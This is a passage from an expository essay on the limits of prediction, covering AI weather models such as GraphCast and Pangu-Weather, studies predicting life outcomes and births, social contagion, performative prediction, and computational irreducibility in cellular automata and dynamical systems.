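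The ten-day squared error fell by 86 percent on average and by at least 77 percent in every case, which means the typical size of an error fell by about 63 percent. For 61 of the starting times, the researchers also tuned the forecasts to 32 days of weather. They had to store each number with 64 bits instead of 32, because the longer forecasts needed finer adjustments than 32 bits could represent. Forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns then had statistically significant skill up to 33 days, and by the usual standard they were useful for 27.5 days.

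These were hindcasts, tuned using the same weather they were supposed to predict. Nearly all of the 33 days fall within the 32-day tuning period. The forecasts tuned on two weeks of weather are a better test, because they then ran without further tuning. After day 14 their errors grew at about the normal rate, and their advantage was gone by about day 30. A fresh forecast started on day 14 would probably also have had an advantage for roughly that long.

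Chaos alone doesn't rule out such a result. As with the logistic map, later readings can determine the starting state more accurately than direct measurement did. *Exploring the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with Machine Learning Models* (Hakim, Vonich and Snyder, 2025) suggests a similar explanation, called shadowing, in which a well-chosen starting state lets an imperfect model stay close to the real path for a long time.

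Vonich and Hakim argue that Lorenz's limit should have prevented this. GraphCast can't represent small-scale motions, so if errors in those motions quickly ruined forecasts of large-scale weather, no starting state should have let it follow the real atmosphere for a month. They infer that small-scale errors may affect large-scale weather only weakly.

This is a serious argument, but the tuning might have corrected GraphCast's own flaws as well as errors in the recorded weather. The researchers tested this by giving the tuned starting states to a second AI model, Pangu-Weather. At four days, the tuning cut GraphCast's error by 62 percent but Pangu-Weather's by only 21 percent. Some of the difference arose because Pangu-Weather could use only part of the tuned data. The researchers conclude that the tuning both improved the starting conditions and made corrections specific to GraphCast.

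They also argue that the adjustments could not simply store the answer, because the number of adjusted values is only 1.6 percent of the number of values in the weather they had to match. But weather maps six hours apart look much alike, so the later weather contains far fewer independent facts than it has values.

Some of the corrections look physically real. On average, the corrections strengthened the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, and other evidence suggests that ERA5 makes this circulation too weak. But applying the average correction to every forecast reduced the error by only 1 to 2 percent. Most of the benefit came from corrections specific to a single date, and nobody yet knows how to find those before the weather happens.

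### Models without a butterfly effect

AI weather models may be easier to steer than the real atmosphere because they leave out the fastest error growth. Selz and Craig found this gap in Pangu-Weather, and Chen and colleagues have since tested four newer models built to produce ensembles. In all four, errors spread from smaller to larger scales over five days, but the models poorly reproduced the rapid early growth at small scales. Chen and colleagues used forecasts from only one starting date.

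Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace the missing error growth to training data that leaves out small, fast motions. They tested this on Lorenz 96, a simplified system with eight slow variables, which represent large-scale weather, and 256 fast ones. They trained 12 networks of the same design on data with different amounts of detail. The networks trained on the full data reproduced something like the butterfly effect. Those trained only on the slow variables at long intervals did not, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times more accurate. In these networks, errors in the slow variables grew at about an eighth of the true rate.

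The researchers found the same trade-off in Pangu-Weather, which has separate versions that step forward 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. The 24-hour version gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days and the one-hour version for only 2.0 days, but the one-hour version's errors grew more like a physics model's. The one-hour version reuses its own output 24 times as often, so accumulated mistakes probably account for part of its shorter range.

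One possible explanation for the AI models' accuracy is that they learn the average effect of small motions on large ones without simulating the small motions themselves. A physics model with finer boxes gains detail but also fast-growing errors. If this explanation is right, a model that simulates more of the atmosphere can be worse at predicting the part people want to know about.

They also trained networks to calculate past weather from present weather. Physics equations become unstable almost at once when run backwards, because friction and heat flow have erased small differences that the equations would have to recover. Yet a network trained on ERA5 was useful for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. The system it had learned was evidently smoother than the real atmosphere.

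This weakens the case for a month of predictability but doesn't refute it. Vonich and Hakim compared GraphCast with the recorded weather, not with another run of GraphCast, so a smooth model alone can't explain the match. It is still unclear how much of the match came from tuning.

### How far ahead weather might be predictable

Estimates of the limit differ partly because studies measure it differently. Earlier studies typically measured how long it takes for two nearly identical model runs to become no more alike than weather from unrelated dates, or for an ensemble to spread out as widely as the normal range of weather. The figures above for Pangu-Weather and GraphCast instead count a forecast as useful while the correlation between forecast and actual departures from the average for the time of year is above 0.6. The table compares the newer results with several earlier estimates cited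 by Vonich and Hakim, including one by Fuqing Zhang and colleagues in 2019.

| Horizon | What the figure describes |
|---|---|
| 9.3 days | Useful forecasts from Pangu-Weather's 24-hour version |
| About 15 days | Zhang and colleagues' estimate for the mid-latitudes if starting errors were a tenth of today's |
| 17 days, or over 20 in the tropics | Time for tiny differences between two runs of the same detailed model to stop growing |
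| About 23 days | Skill of an ensemble, which averages out random errors |
| 27.5 days | Useful hindcasts from GraphCast after tuning to later weather |

The limit also depends on what forecasters are predicting. Bauer and colleagues put it at hours to days for small-scale events, one to two weeks for severe weather, about a month for large-scale patterns and about a season for shifts in the global circulation. They note that forecasters can predict the sea temperature changes of El Niño three to four months ahead.

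Physics World's *How far ahead can we predict the weather?* describes a much higher limit proposed by Wei Zhang and Zoltan Toth. They argue that a sealed atmosphere could be predicted forever if its state were known perfectly. The real atmosphere absorbs sunlight, which carries random quantum noise, so all information about the starting state is lost once sunlight has replaced all of the atmosphere's energy. They calculate that this takes about 129 days. That may be a valid upper limit, but they deliberately left out how errors grow, and chaos could make forecasts useless long before then.

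The 2019 estimate of about 15 days is more relevant to what forecasters could achieve. According to Hakim and colleagues, errors in current forecasts double every 1 to 1.5 days, so a tenfold cut in the starting error would add about three to five days, broadly in line with the estimate. Faster computers could help by extracting more information from existing observations, but probably not ten times more. In 2015 each ECMWF forecast used only 5 to 10 percent of the available satellite data, but Bauer and colleagues thought this portion contained most of the useful information. They saw the biggest gap in direct measurements of high-altitude winds, especially over the tropics.

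## How far lives and societies can be predicted

Weather forecasters know the equations that govern the atmosphere and collect millions of measurements a day. Social scientists have no such equations for a child's schooling or a country's politics, and may survey a person only once every few years. When their forecasts fail, the cause could be a weak model, which more computing power might improve, or missing information, which it can't supply. Several large studies have tried to find out which matters more.

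### Six outcomes at age 15

The Fragile Families study follows children born in large US cities around the year 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Researchers interviewed the families when the child was born and at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. They also visited homes, tested the children and questioned teachers. In 2017, before releasing the age-15 answers, the organisers held a prediction contest, the Fragile Families Challenge. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the results.

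The 160 teams had 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, all recorded by the time the child was nine. They had to predict six outcomes at age 15. To build their models, they could see those outcomes for half of the families. The organisers scored them on families whose outcomes they had not seen, using a measure called R²:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions ÷ squared error of giving every family the average)

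An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, and an R² of 0 means predictions no better than guessing the average for everyone. The best entries scored about 0.2 for the child's school grades and the family's material hardship, which makes the typical error about 11 percent smaller than guessing the average. They scored only about 0.05 for the child's grit, eviction, and whether the main caregiver lost a job or took job training, which makes the typical error about 2.5 percent smaller.

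The organisers also built a simple benchmark from four variables chosen by an expert. Three were the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth. The fourth was the outcome itself, or something close to it, measured when the child was nine. The best entries were only slightly more accurate than this benchmark, and many were worse.

The teams used many different methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. Combining the predictions hardly improved them, and every team made large errors on the same few families. This suggests that a cleverer method would not have predicted much better from the same records. But the teams had only about 2,100 families to learn from, which may also have limited their accuracy.

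### What the records left out

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families to find out why the predictions had failed (*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*). They chose many children whose grades, which ran from 1.00 to 4.00, were far above or below what the contest's best model had predicted. To avoid leading questions, the main interviewer did not know the children's actual or predicted grades.

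Some of the causes arose after the records ended. Bella had a happy childhood until her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed. She then began to struggle at school. Charles attended an online school and usually did well when he worked in the dining room, where his parents could watch him. In the one term the survey covered, he worked in the basement and often played video games instead. His grade average was 1.75, while the model had predicted 3.15.

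Other causes were already present by age nine, but the survey had missed them or measured them too crudely. An elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school every morning while her mother was involved in illegal activities. Lola's average was 3.75, against a prediction of 3.04. Hennessey and her mother fought physically, and her mother sometimes threw her out of the house. On the survey, Hennessey had described herself as "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available. Hennessey's average was 1.25, against a prediction of 2.71.

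These explanations were made in hindsight, and other children who lose a parent keep their grades up. Still, the interviews show that much can happen to a child that 12,942 variables don't record.

Lundberg and colleagues did not find a short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions, as each case seemed to need different ones. Adding many more questions would lower the irreducible error, but with so few children to learn from, it would also increase the risk of overfitting.

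*On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) objects to treating irreducible error as fixed, especially in forecasts about society, and Bella's case supports this. Nobody could have predicted her father's death when she was nine, but a forecast made the year after he died could have taken it into account. The contest's scores were therefore low partly because forecasters had to predict six years ahead without any new information.

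### Larger searches and larger records

The six outcomes in the contest might have been unusually hard to predict. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) tested this possibility by using data from the same study to predict 484 outcomes at age 15. Training up to 15,160 models for each outcome took 959 hours of computing in total. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31 percent of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average.

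A few outcomes were much easier to predict. The R² was 0.63 for whether the child's main caregiver was married to the other parent, 0.62 for the child's height and 0.53 for household income. Marriages and incomes often last for years, so an earlier answer is a good predictor of a later one.

The researchers then compared each chosen model with a formula that used a single variable. The median gain in R² from the whole search was 0.01. For height, the search raised the R² from 0.33 to 0.62, but a formula with two variables, the child's sex and how tall they had been for their age at nine, also reached 0.62.

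For 31 percent of the outcomes, the search did worse than the single-variable formula, even though that formula was one of the candidates. With only 2,121 families in the data, the search sometimes picked a model that had done well in the selection tests by chance. The study used standard methods, and models pretrained on many other tables of data might do better, as pretrained models have for time series. Cantrell and colleagues leave that question open.

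*Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues, 2023) argues that lives are much more predictable when the data are detailed enough. The researchers used Danish government registers that record jobs, pay, addresses and medical diagnoses day by day for about six million people. Their model, life2vec, is a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models. It treats each event as a short sentence and a life as a sequence of sentences. The researchers first trained it to fill in missing parts of these sequences and to recognise when events were out of order, then trained it further for particular predictions.

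One task was to predict which people aged 30 to 55 would die within four years. Life2vec scored 0.41 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, about 11 percent higher than the other methods. Making one of those methods, an older type of neural network, larger did not improve its score. Life2vec also predicted people's answers to four personality questions better than the older network did, but the difference was statistically significant for only two.

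These results are consistent with those of the Fragile Families Challenge, because death and school grades are different outcomes and the Danish registers contain diagnoses. Life2vec was more accurate for people with more health events on record. Savcisens and colleagues attribute much of its versatility to the dataset.

A Dutch contest provides a better comparison because its teams predicted the same event from two very different sources. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes how 147 researchers tried to predict who would have a child in 2021–2023, using information from 2020 or earlier. One source was a survey with known outcomes for 1,382 people aged 18 to 45. The other was the national registers, which cover all nearly six million residents of that age and mostly go back to the mid-1990s.

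The contest used the F1 score, which is 1 for perfect predictions. It combines two measures: what proportion of the people who had a child were identified by the model, and what proportion of the people it identified had a child.

| Prediction method | Registers | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| A few basic facts, such as age, partner and existing children | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Stated intention to have children, and nothing else | not recorded | 0.64 |
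| Life2vec, trained further for this task | 0.57 | not tried |
| A large language model, trained further for this task | 0.57 | not tried |
| Best entry, a combination of decision trees | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Estimated ceiling | 0.88–0.96 | 0.86–0.94 |

The survey's lead is partly due to its larger share of people who had a child, which makes a high F1 score easier to reach. After the researchers adjusted for this, the best survey model's score was 0.63, still no worse than the best register model's. When they tested both models on the same people, the register model made larger errors.

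Adding more people to the training data had a limited effect. The best register model scored 0.50 when trained on as few people as the survey had, and 0.59 when trained on about four million. Most of that gain came from the first 100,000 people. The survey's advantage came largely from asking people whether they intended to have children and when. Without those answers, the survey models did much worse. People who answer these questions have already taken into account their relationship, health, money and hopes, including many things no register contains.

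To estimate how predictable births could be at best, Sivak and colleagues simulated a population in which everyone with a partner and a wish for a child tried continuously to conceive. The simulation randomly determined when they conceived and whether the pregnancy lasted, and randomly added some births from failed contraception. They then measured how well a model could predict these births from age, partnership and intentions alone. The result depends on what share of real births follow contraceptive failure, and they tried values from 1 to 17 percent.

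The best survey model scored well below this ceiling, so chance in conception and pregnancy doesn't explain all of its errors. Very different methods reached similar scores and tended to fail on the same people, which suggests that missing information is the main problem. But the teams built their models in 2024, and Sivak and colleagues caution that more computing power combined with more data might change these results.

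### Hits that differ between identical worlds

Groups are often easier to predict than individuals, because individual surprises partly cancel out. Cantrell and colleagues found a small effect of this kind. Measures that combined several survey answers had a median R² of 0.06, compared with 0.02 for the rest. But surprises cancel only if they are fairly independent, and when people copy one another, the effect of an early chance event can grow instead.

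Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, ran an experiment on a website called Music Lab. Its 14,341 visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others also saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The site randomly assigned this second group to eight separate "worlds", each with its own download counts that started at zero.

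The worlds produced different hits. A song's share of downloads varied more between worlds than between groups of visitors who had chosen independently. In a second version of the experiment, the site listed the most downloaded songs first, which strengthened the influence of earlier visitors. Hits became bigger and harder to predict. The songs that independent listeners liked best rarely did badly and the ones they liked least rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

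The researchers concluded that knowing more about the songs or the visitors could not remove this uncertainty. That is true of general knowledge, such as the average taste of each world's visitors, because random assignment made the groups alike. But each group still contained different people, who arrived in a different order. A forecaster who knew each visitor's taste and arrival time might have predicted the early downloads, and therefore much of the later downloading. No record company has this information, and a faster computer would not provide it.

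Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, looked for a similar limit on Twitter. They tried to predict how many times other users would repost a link, using only information available before anyone had shared it. Their data covered 852 million posts by 51 million users in February 2015. Models that used only facts about the content, such as its topic and source, had an R² below 0.05. Adding facts about the user raised it to 0.48 at best, but the average number of reposts the user's earlier posts had received predicted almost as well alone.

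They then simulated posts spreading through a network of seven million users. Each person who shared a post passed it on to each contact with a fixed probability. The researchers ran every combination of post and starting user 1,000 times, so differences between runs of the same combination came only from chance. If all posts were equally contagious, a forecaster who knew everything about the starting conditions could reach an R² of 0.93.

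The ceiling fell to 0.60 when the posts' contagiousness varied by just 15 percent, even if the forecaster knew each post's exact value. This is probably because the more contagious posts spread much further and much less evenly, so chance accounts for more of the total variation. In another test, the ceiling also fell, from an R² of 0.8 to below 0.6, when the error in the forecaster's estimate of contagiousness rose from 20 to 30 percent.

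Martin and colleagues infer that their real-world score of 0.48 may be close to the practical limit. The simulation supports this only if real sharing is as random as they assumed. They treated each person's decision as a weighted coin toss, but someone who knew which followers were awake, bored or interested in the subject could predict some of those decisions. The 0.60 ceiling applies to a forecaster who knows how contagious a post is and who started it, but nothing about the individuals it will reach.

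A hit is much easier to predict once it has started to spread. A film's opening weekend, for instance, is a good guide to its total earnings. Martin and colleagues excluded such forecasts because a studio can't use them to decide which film to make. But watching the first few hours may improve a forecast's accuracy more than any amount of calculation beforehand.

### Experts and the long run

The best-known evidence on long-range political forecasts is Tetlock's study of experts from 1987 to 2003, in which simple rules beat every group of experts. Accuracy fell towards chance for events three to five years ahead. In a 2009 article that Sotala quotes, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein noted that the experts' long-term forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. They blamed the complexity of history rather than the experts, and called the task "simply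 impossible".

Kahneman and Klein, who had long disagreed about whether to trust experts' intuition, agreed that it can be reliable under two conditions. There must be stable links between observable signs and what happens next, and people must have long practice with quick, clear feedback. They judged that medicine and firefighting have fairly stable links, while the prices of individual shares and long-term politics have almost none. Poker and war have stable links but also involve a lot of luck, so skill improves average results but doesn't guarantee a win.

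In their thought experiment, the three fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao are all female instead. The twentieth century would surely have been very different, but nobody can say how. If each egg had an even chance of being female, the chance that all three would be was one in eight. No observer in 1870 could have measured anything that would show whether this would happen.

This is a strong argument against forecasting a century of political history in detail, but a much weaker one against forecasting the next five years. By 1935 all three men were adults with known careers and opinions, so their sex was no longer a source of uncertainty. Many long-term trends, such as the spread of electricity, also depended much less on any one person.

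The experts' poor record doesn't prove that the task is impossible either. Someone who makes five-year forecasts waits five years for feedback, so by Kahneman and Klein's account they could hardly develop skill even if there were signs to learn from. If simple rules beat the experts, the events must have contained some regularity that the experts failed to use. The superforecasters' later success shows that people can use more of this regularity, though mostly on questions that are settled within about a year.

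Sotala replies that predictability depends partly on the observer's tools. Weather forecasters relied mostly on guesswork when they had almost no reliable signs to go on, but modern meteorology gave them some. In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau listed weather forecasters, chess masters and test pilots among the experts who perform well, and intelligence analysts, parole officers and stockbrokers among those who perform badly. Sotala suggests that a more capable mind might find reliable signs where humans see none.

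The history of meteorology supports him up to a point. Better tools improved weather forecasts, but forecasters also had physical laws to build their models on and daily practice. Political forecasters have no equivalent laws, and wars are too rare for daily practice.

Sotala cites research in which a computer judged people's personalities from their Facebook "likes" slightly more accurately than their friends did. This shows that a machine can find signs that people overlook. But the computer inferred what people were already like, which is easier than predicting what will happen to them.

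Sotala's better argument is that forecasters can still predict what follows a surprise. Tetlock and Gardner concede that superforecasters may not be able to foresee an attack like that of September 11, 2001. Once it has happened, though, they can forecast what comes next, such as whether the United States would threaten the Taliban with military action if they refused to hand over Osama bin Laden. A political forecaster can make a new forecast every day, as a meteorologist does, instead of predicting the next five years all at once. A machine that could absorb the news and redo thousands of forecasts within minutes would have a real advantage, even if its five-year forecasts were poor.

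### An exact copy of a brain

If social forecasts fail for lack of information about individuals, the most complete remedy imaginable would be to run a full copy of a person's brain on a computer to predict what that person will do. Heninger argues against this in AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023). Single neurons and networks of neurons can behave chaotically, and where they do, the Lyapunov time is typically less than a second. He concludes that even the most accurate copy physically possible would stop matching the original after about a second.

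The horizon formula suggests a slightly longer time. A copy accurate to one part in a billion would stay close to the original for about 21 Lyapunov times, which could be as long as 20 seconds. But making the copy a thousand times more accurate would add less than seven seconds, so Heninger is right that no realistic gain in precision would let the copy track a chaotic brain for a day.

It is less certain how much of the brain's activity is chaotic in this way. AI Impacts acknowledges that neurons can also behave non-chaotically, and that chaos is hard to distinguish from noise in whole-brain recordings, except in unusual cases such as epileptic seizures. Chaos in the neurons also does not necessarily make a person's behaviour chaotic. Someone whose neurons fire in a different pattern every morning can still give the same name, speak the same language and take the same train to work.

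Heninger concedes that some behaviour may depend on parts of the brain that are not chaotic, or on averages that stay stable even when the details don't. People can also predict one another by imagining themselves in the other person's place, which works because their brains are built alike. A forecaster might therefore be able to say how likely a person is to do something, even when it is impossible to say exactly what they will do. Heninger adds that this could also fail if the probabilities themselves change chaotically.

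He compares the brain to the weather and claims that a detailed model predicts worse than historical statistics beyond one Lyapunov time. But detailed weather models remain useful for several Lyapunov times. A forecaster with a good simulation of a brain could also run it many times from slightly different starting states to estimate the odds of each action.

The Dutch contest suggests that such odds can hold for years. People's answers to a single question about whether they wanted a child helped predict births up to three years later, regardless of what happened in their brains in the meantime. Chaos in the brain is a more serious obstacle when an outcome depends on one person's choice at one moment, such as a leader deciding whether to order an attack. If the leader is close to undecided, even a perfect brain scan from the day before might give only the odds of each choice.

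## Forecasts that alter events, and processes with no shortcut

A leader who hears a forecast of their own decision can do the opposite. Measuring the leader's brain more exactly wouldn't solve this, because the forecast is one of the causes of the decision. Clairaut didn't have this problem, since publishing a date for the comet's return had no effect on the comet.

### The El Farol bar

In *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (1994), the economist W. Brian Arthur imagines 100 people who decide separately each week whether to go to El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe with Irish music on Thursday nights. The evening is enjoyable only if fewer than 60 come, so people go if they expect fewer than 60 and stay home if they expect more. They know how many came in past weeks but can't consult one another.

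Suppose 100 people each go to a bar only if they expect a quiet night, and they all expect the same attendance as last week. If 35 people came last week, all 100 go. The next week they all expect a crowd, so nobody goes, and the week after that everybody goes again. A more sophisticated forecasting method would also fail if everyone used it, because any forecast of a quiet night would fill the bar.

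Arthur then simulated people who used different methods. Each person got a random handful of forecasting rules, such as "the average of the last four weeks" or "the same as five weeks ago", and followed whichever had been most accurate so far. Weekly attendance rose and fell, but its average always settled at 60. On average, 40 percent of the rules in use predicted more than 60 people and 60 percent predicted fewer. If 70 percent had predicted more than 60 for a long time, only about 30 people would have come, and people would have switched to rules that predicted about 30.

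Regular cycles soon disappeared. If the bar was full every third week, people using rules based on that cycle stayed home on those nights, which ended the cycle. Arthur expected that more intelligent rules would not change the overall result.

### Publishing a forecast that comes true

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because people's reactions to a public forecast can make it false. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) describes two replies from 1954, one by Herbert Simon and one by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani. Both replies proved that a forecaster who allows for these reactions can sometimes publish a forecast that comes true.

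Their proofs require the outcome to change without jumps as the forecast changes. Let g(p) be the outcome when the forecaster publishes p, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. The forecast is correct if g(p) = p. The outcome can't be lower than a forecast of 0 or higher than a forecast of 1, so as p rises from 0 to 1, the difference g(p) − p starts at zero or above and ends at zero or below. If g has no jumps, the difference must equal zero for some p.

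Arthur's bar breaks this condition, because attendance jumps from 100 to 0 as the published forecast passes 60. But suppose people differ in how much crowding they tolerate, with limits spread evenly from 40 to 80. If the bar publishes a forecast F in that range, the people with limits above F will come:

attendance = 100 × (80 − F) / 40

Attendance equals the forecast F when F is about 57, so the bar can publish a forecast of 57 and about 57 people will come. The calculation takes one line of algebra, but the forecaster needs to know how people react to the forecast, and extra computing power can't supply that knowledge without data.

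Smooth reactions are not always enough in a more realistic economy. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) studied a model of trade under uncertainty and found that, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

### Learning how people react

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues brought the problem into machine learning in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Developers often notice only that their data have changed, and retrain the model on the latest results. The researchers worked out when repeated retraining leads to a stable forecast, one that matches the outcomes that follow when people act on it.

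Retraining can fail even when a correct forecast exists. Suppose the bar with varied limits first publishes a forecast of 50, and 75 people come. It then publishes 75, and about 12 come. It then publishes 12, and all 100 come. Each new forecast overcorrects for the one before. A bar that moved its forecast only a quarter of the way towards the latest attendance would publish 50, then 56, then 57.

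Some reactions do have jumps. School counsellors often give extra help to students whose predicted chance of success is below a fixed cutoff, so a tiny change in the forecast can determine whether a student gets help. Perdomo shows that a forecaster can deal with jumps by choosing at random between forecasts. In one of his examples, an event is one percentage point more likely than the forecast if the forecast is 50% or lower, and one point less likely if it is higher. No single forecast is correct, but a forecaster who chooses between 50% and a tiny bit more by coin toss is right on average, because the two errors cancel.

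Perdomo's method learns such a mixture by publishing forecasts and observing the results, and it needs little more computation than ordinary machine learning. But its guaranteed error shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts, so cutting it to a tenth takes 100 times as many. The way people react also has to stay the same throughout. A lender might collect enough results, but an election forecaster couldn't, because the same election can't be repeated thousands of times.

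*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the result to any learning method whose average error eventually becomes no worse than that of the best fixed model chosen in hindsight. All such methods converge to stable forecasts.

A stable forecast can still be useless. In Perdomo's coin-toss example, the stable forecast is always about 50%, so its Brier score is 0.25, the same as blind guessing. If the forecaster published 0% instead, the event would happen 1% of the time and the score would be 0.01. The forecast can change even the irreducible error in this example, because the event's true probability depends on what is forecast. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) also gives cases where the stable forecast is the worst one available.

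*Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* points out that a forecaster rewarded for accuracy may gain by making events more predictable. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) distinguish learning about people from steering them. A platform that influences millions of users could build an excellent forecasting record partly by steering them.

### Computing power relative to rivals

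In a market, an accurate forecast is profitable only if other traders haven't already acted on it. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event happens, and the best available information makes the event 70% likely. If the contract costs 60 cents, a trader who works this out can expect to make 10 cents. Once rivals work it out too, they buy until the price reaches 70 cents, and the forecast is no longer profitable even though it is still accurate.

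Such an advantage can shrink quickly, as measured by the avoidable part of the Brier score, (p − q)². If a trader is typically 2 percentage points from the best probability and the market is 10 points away, the trader leads by 0.0096. If the market's error falls to 4 points, the lead falls by seven-eighths, to 0.0012. An AI that profits on a prediction market has therefore shown that it forecasts better than the other traders, but not how close it is to the limit.

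The same happens in games. Thompson and colleagues estimate that ten times more computing power adds 242 rating points to a chess program. Under the standard rating formula, that raises its expected score against a previously equal opponent from 50 to about 80 percent. If the opponent gets the same upgrade, the expected score returns to 50 percent, although both programs now play much better.

Arthur's simulation involved no chance once each person had their rules. Someone who knew everyone's rules could therefore have calculated each week's attendance in advance and gone only on good nights. If all 100 people had done this, they would all have made the same choice and been wrong. Kakade and Foster, in *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium*, consider players who all act on one public forecast whose probabilities match how often things happen. Over time, their play approaches a mixture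 of Nash equilibria, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

### Computational irreducibility

Some processes are hard to predict even when nobody reacts to the forecast and the forecaster knows the rule and the exact starting state. The physicist Stephen Wolfram called such processes computationally irreducible. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) explains that learning the state of such a process after n steps requires working through all n steps.

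Chaos alone doesn't make a process irreducible. Given a precise enough starting value, a computer can skip to the millionth step of the logistic map by moving a million places along the binary digits of θ.

Wolfram's best-known examples are cellular automata, which are rows or grids of cells that all update together according to the states of their neighbours. In the one called Rule 110, each cell is 0 or 1. A 0 copies the cell to its right, and a 1 stays 1 unless both of its neighbours are 1. Starting from a single 1, the first six rows are:

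1 → 11 → 111 → 1101 → 11111 → 110001

With a suitable starting row, this simple rule can run any computer program, so predicting what it will do is, in general, as hard as predicting what any program will do.

Predicting Rule 110 is P-complete, which means that a fast parallel method for it would give one for every problem in P. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A fast parallel method uses many processors to solve a problem in a time that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the size, and the problems that have one form the class NC. Most experts doubt that such a method exists for Rule 110, but ruling it out depends on the unproved assumption that P ≠ NC. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) concludes that a forecaster must simulate every step of Rule 110 in order, which is a stronger claim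 than researchers have proved, even under that assumption.

A process can be this hard to predict even if its rule favours agreement. In the two-dimensional majority rule, each cell takes the state of most of its four neighbours, or keeps its own if they are evenly split. The grid always ends up either frozen or alternating between two patterns. In 1997 the physicist Cristopher Moore conjectured that a fast parallel method could predict it. *The Two-Dimensional Majority Rule is P-Complete* (Montealegre and Ríos-Wilson, October 2026) proves that no such method exists unless P = NC. The proof builds wires and logic gates out of cells and represents true and false by when a signal arrives, which lets two signals cross without mixing.

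Their proof uses specially arranged starting patterns and concerns the exact state of one cell. For random starting patterns, earlier researchers found conditions under which every cell ends up in the same state, so a forecaster can sometimes predict the usual outcome without following each cell.

Proofs about particular automata are still difficult. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (2026) proves that a finite starting pattern in another of Wolfram's automata can't produce a cell whose value never changes. The suggested next step is to rule out cells that repeat a longer pattern forever. Such repetition would provide an obvious shortcut for predicting the cell, and it has not been ruled out, so Wolfram's general idea of irreducibility still goes well beyond what anyone has proved.

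An irreducible process can still be predicted if a computer calculates each step faster than it happens. ECMWF's computer, for example, works through ten days of weather in a few hours. Doubling a computer's speed doubles the number of steps it can calculate in the same time, a much larger gain than extra precision brings in a chaotic system. But if the process can't be split up, the speed of each processor matters more than the number of processors.

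Approximate forecasts can also avoid many of the steps. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped neighbouring cells into larger cells and looked at them only at intervals. They found rules for the larger cells that work without the details, even for an automaton that can run any program. *Prediction* (2010) identifies this automaton as Rule 110 and says it becomes relatively simple and predictable when viewed this way. Israeli and Goldenfeld's longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, argues that almost every cellular automaton can be simplified at a large enough scale.

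Averaging lets people predict the temperature of a room without following about 10²⁵ air molecules. It works only for questions about the larger pattern. If a program running on Rule 110 gives its answer in a single cell, a forecast that averages over that cell may lose it.

### Moore's undecidable particle

Some questions about what will ever happen cannot be answered even by calculating every step. Moore (1990), in *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems*, showed that a particle bouncing between curved mirrors can act as a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. The digits of the particle's position represent the tape. The mirrors change some digits and shift the rest left or right, and any program can be run with a finite number of mirrors.

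Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. In Moore's system, the program stops when the particle enters a certain region. So no algorithm can tell, for every starting position, whether the particle will ever get there, even if the position is known exactly. Moore gives the example of a program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem and stops if it finds one. The theorem was unproved in 1990, so predicting whether that program would stop would have meant proving or disproving it.

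Approximate forecasts don't fully solve this problem. The logistic map has predictable long-run averages, but Moore found that no algorithm can, in general, calculate such averages for his systems or tell whether their motion is chaotic.

The question can be answered if it includes a deadline. A computer can determine whether the particle will enter the region within a million bounces by simulating those bounces. Nearly all practical forecasts have a deadline, so Moore's result rarely limits them directly.

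The proof also assumes that a particle's position can store endless digits. In a device one metre wide, 33 binary digits specify a position to within about the width of an atom. A real device could therefore store only a short tape, and small disturbances would corrupt it. Moore called his systems "somewhat contrived", though he thought that three bodies moving under gravity might be equally complex. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that physicists have since found undecidable questions in a growing number of physical systems.

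### Machines that predict each other

The physicist David Wolpert found limits on prediction that would hold even for a forecaster with unlimited computing power in a world without chaos. In *Physical limits of inference* (2007), he derives them from the fact that a forecaster is part of the world it predicts.

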